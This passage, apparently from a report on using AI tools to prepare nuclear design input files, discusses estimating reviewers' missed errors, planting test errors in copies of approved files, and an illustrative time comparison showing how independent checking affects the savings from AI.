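Two reviewers can produce a similar estimate without any planted errors. Suppose one finds 16 real errors in a licensing chapter, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 16 × 15 ÷ 12 = 20. Together they have found 19, so about one remains. If both tend to overlook the same subtle errors, the true total will be higher.

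Planting errors and reviewing the altered files takes time, and a planted error is a hazard if it ends up in a real calculation. The safest approach is to plant errors in copies of old, approved files and keep the copies out of the project's records. Someone other than the reviewer should hold the list of planted errors and confirm afterwards that all the copies have been deleted.

A project could use the same tests to measure how much work one reviewer can handle. If its engineers found 85 per cent of planted errors when reviewing five files a day and 65 per cent when reviewing ten, the faster pace would more than double the share they missed. The pathology study gives only limited support for a strict time rule, since time pressure did not make wrong advice more persuasive.

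If the volume each reviewer can check is limited and a tool writes files six times as fast, the project needs more reviewers or has to let files wait.

### Does full review cancel the time saved?

Guerra and Khlaaf's objection that careful review would take longer than working without AI also applies to input files. Some support comes from a randomised trial in medicine, described in *AI Consilium*, in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took more time.

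Whether it holds for design work depends on how the tool presents its output and how independent the second check has to be. To illustrate with invented times, suppose an engineer needs 20 hours to prepare an input file with 50 values, and a second engineer needs 8 hours to verify it. With an AI tool, the first engineer spends one hour setting up the task and three hours judging the assumptions and the model. Checking each value takes 3 minutes if the tool shows the source page and 10 minutes if the engineer has to find it. A second team would need 20 hours to build its own model and 2 hours to compare results, but this would replace the 8-hour verification.

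| Method | First engineer | Independent check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 hours | 8 hours | 28 hours |
| AI, with source pages | 6.5 hours | 8 hours | 14.5 hours |
| AI, without source pages | 12.3 hours | 8 hours | 20.3 hours |
| AI, with source pages, and a second team's model | 6.5 hours | 22 hours | 28.5 hours |

In this example, checking every value still leaves a saving of almost half, mainly because nuclear rules require an independent check with or without AI. Building a second model by hand eliminates the saving. The example may overstate the saving, since a verifier might need more than 8 hours when no colleague can explain why the file looks as it does.

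A project could reserve the second team for calculations with little margin. An error of 5 kilopascals in the friction loss does not change the conclusion if the pump has 50 kilopascals to spare, but it could hide the fact that the pump is too weak if the margin is only 3 kilopascals. But the margin comes from the calculation under review, so an engineer should estimate it by hand, with values taken from the original documents, before deciding how much checking the file needs.
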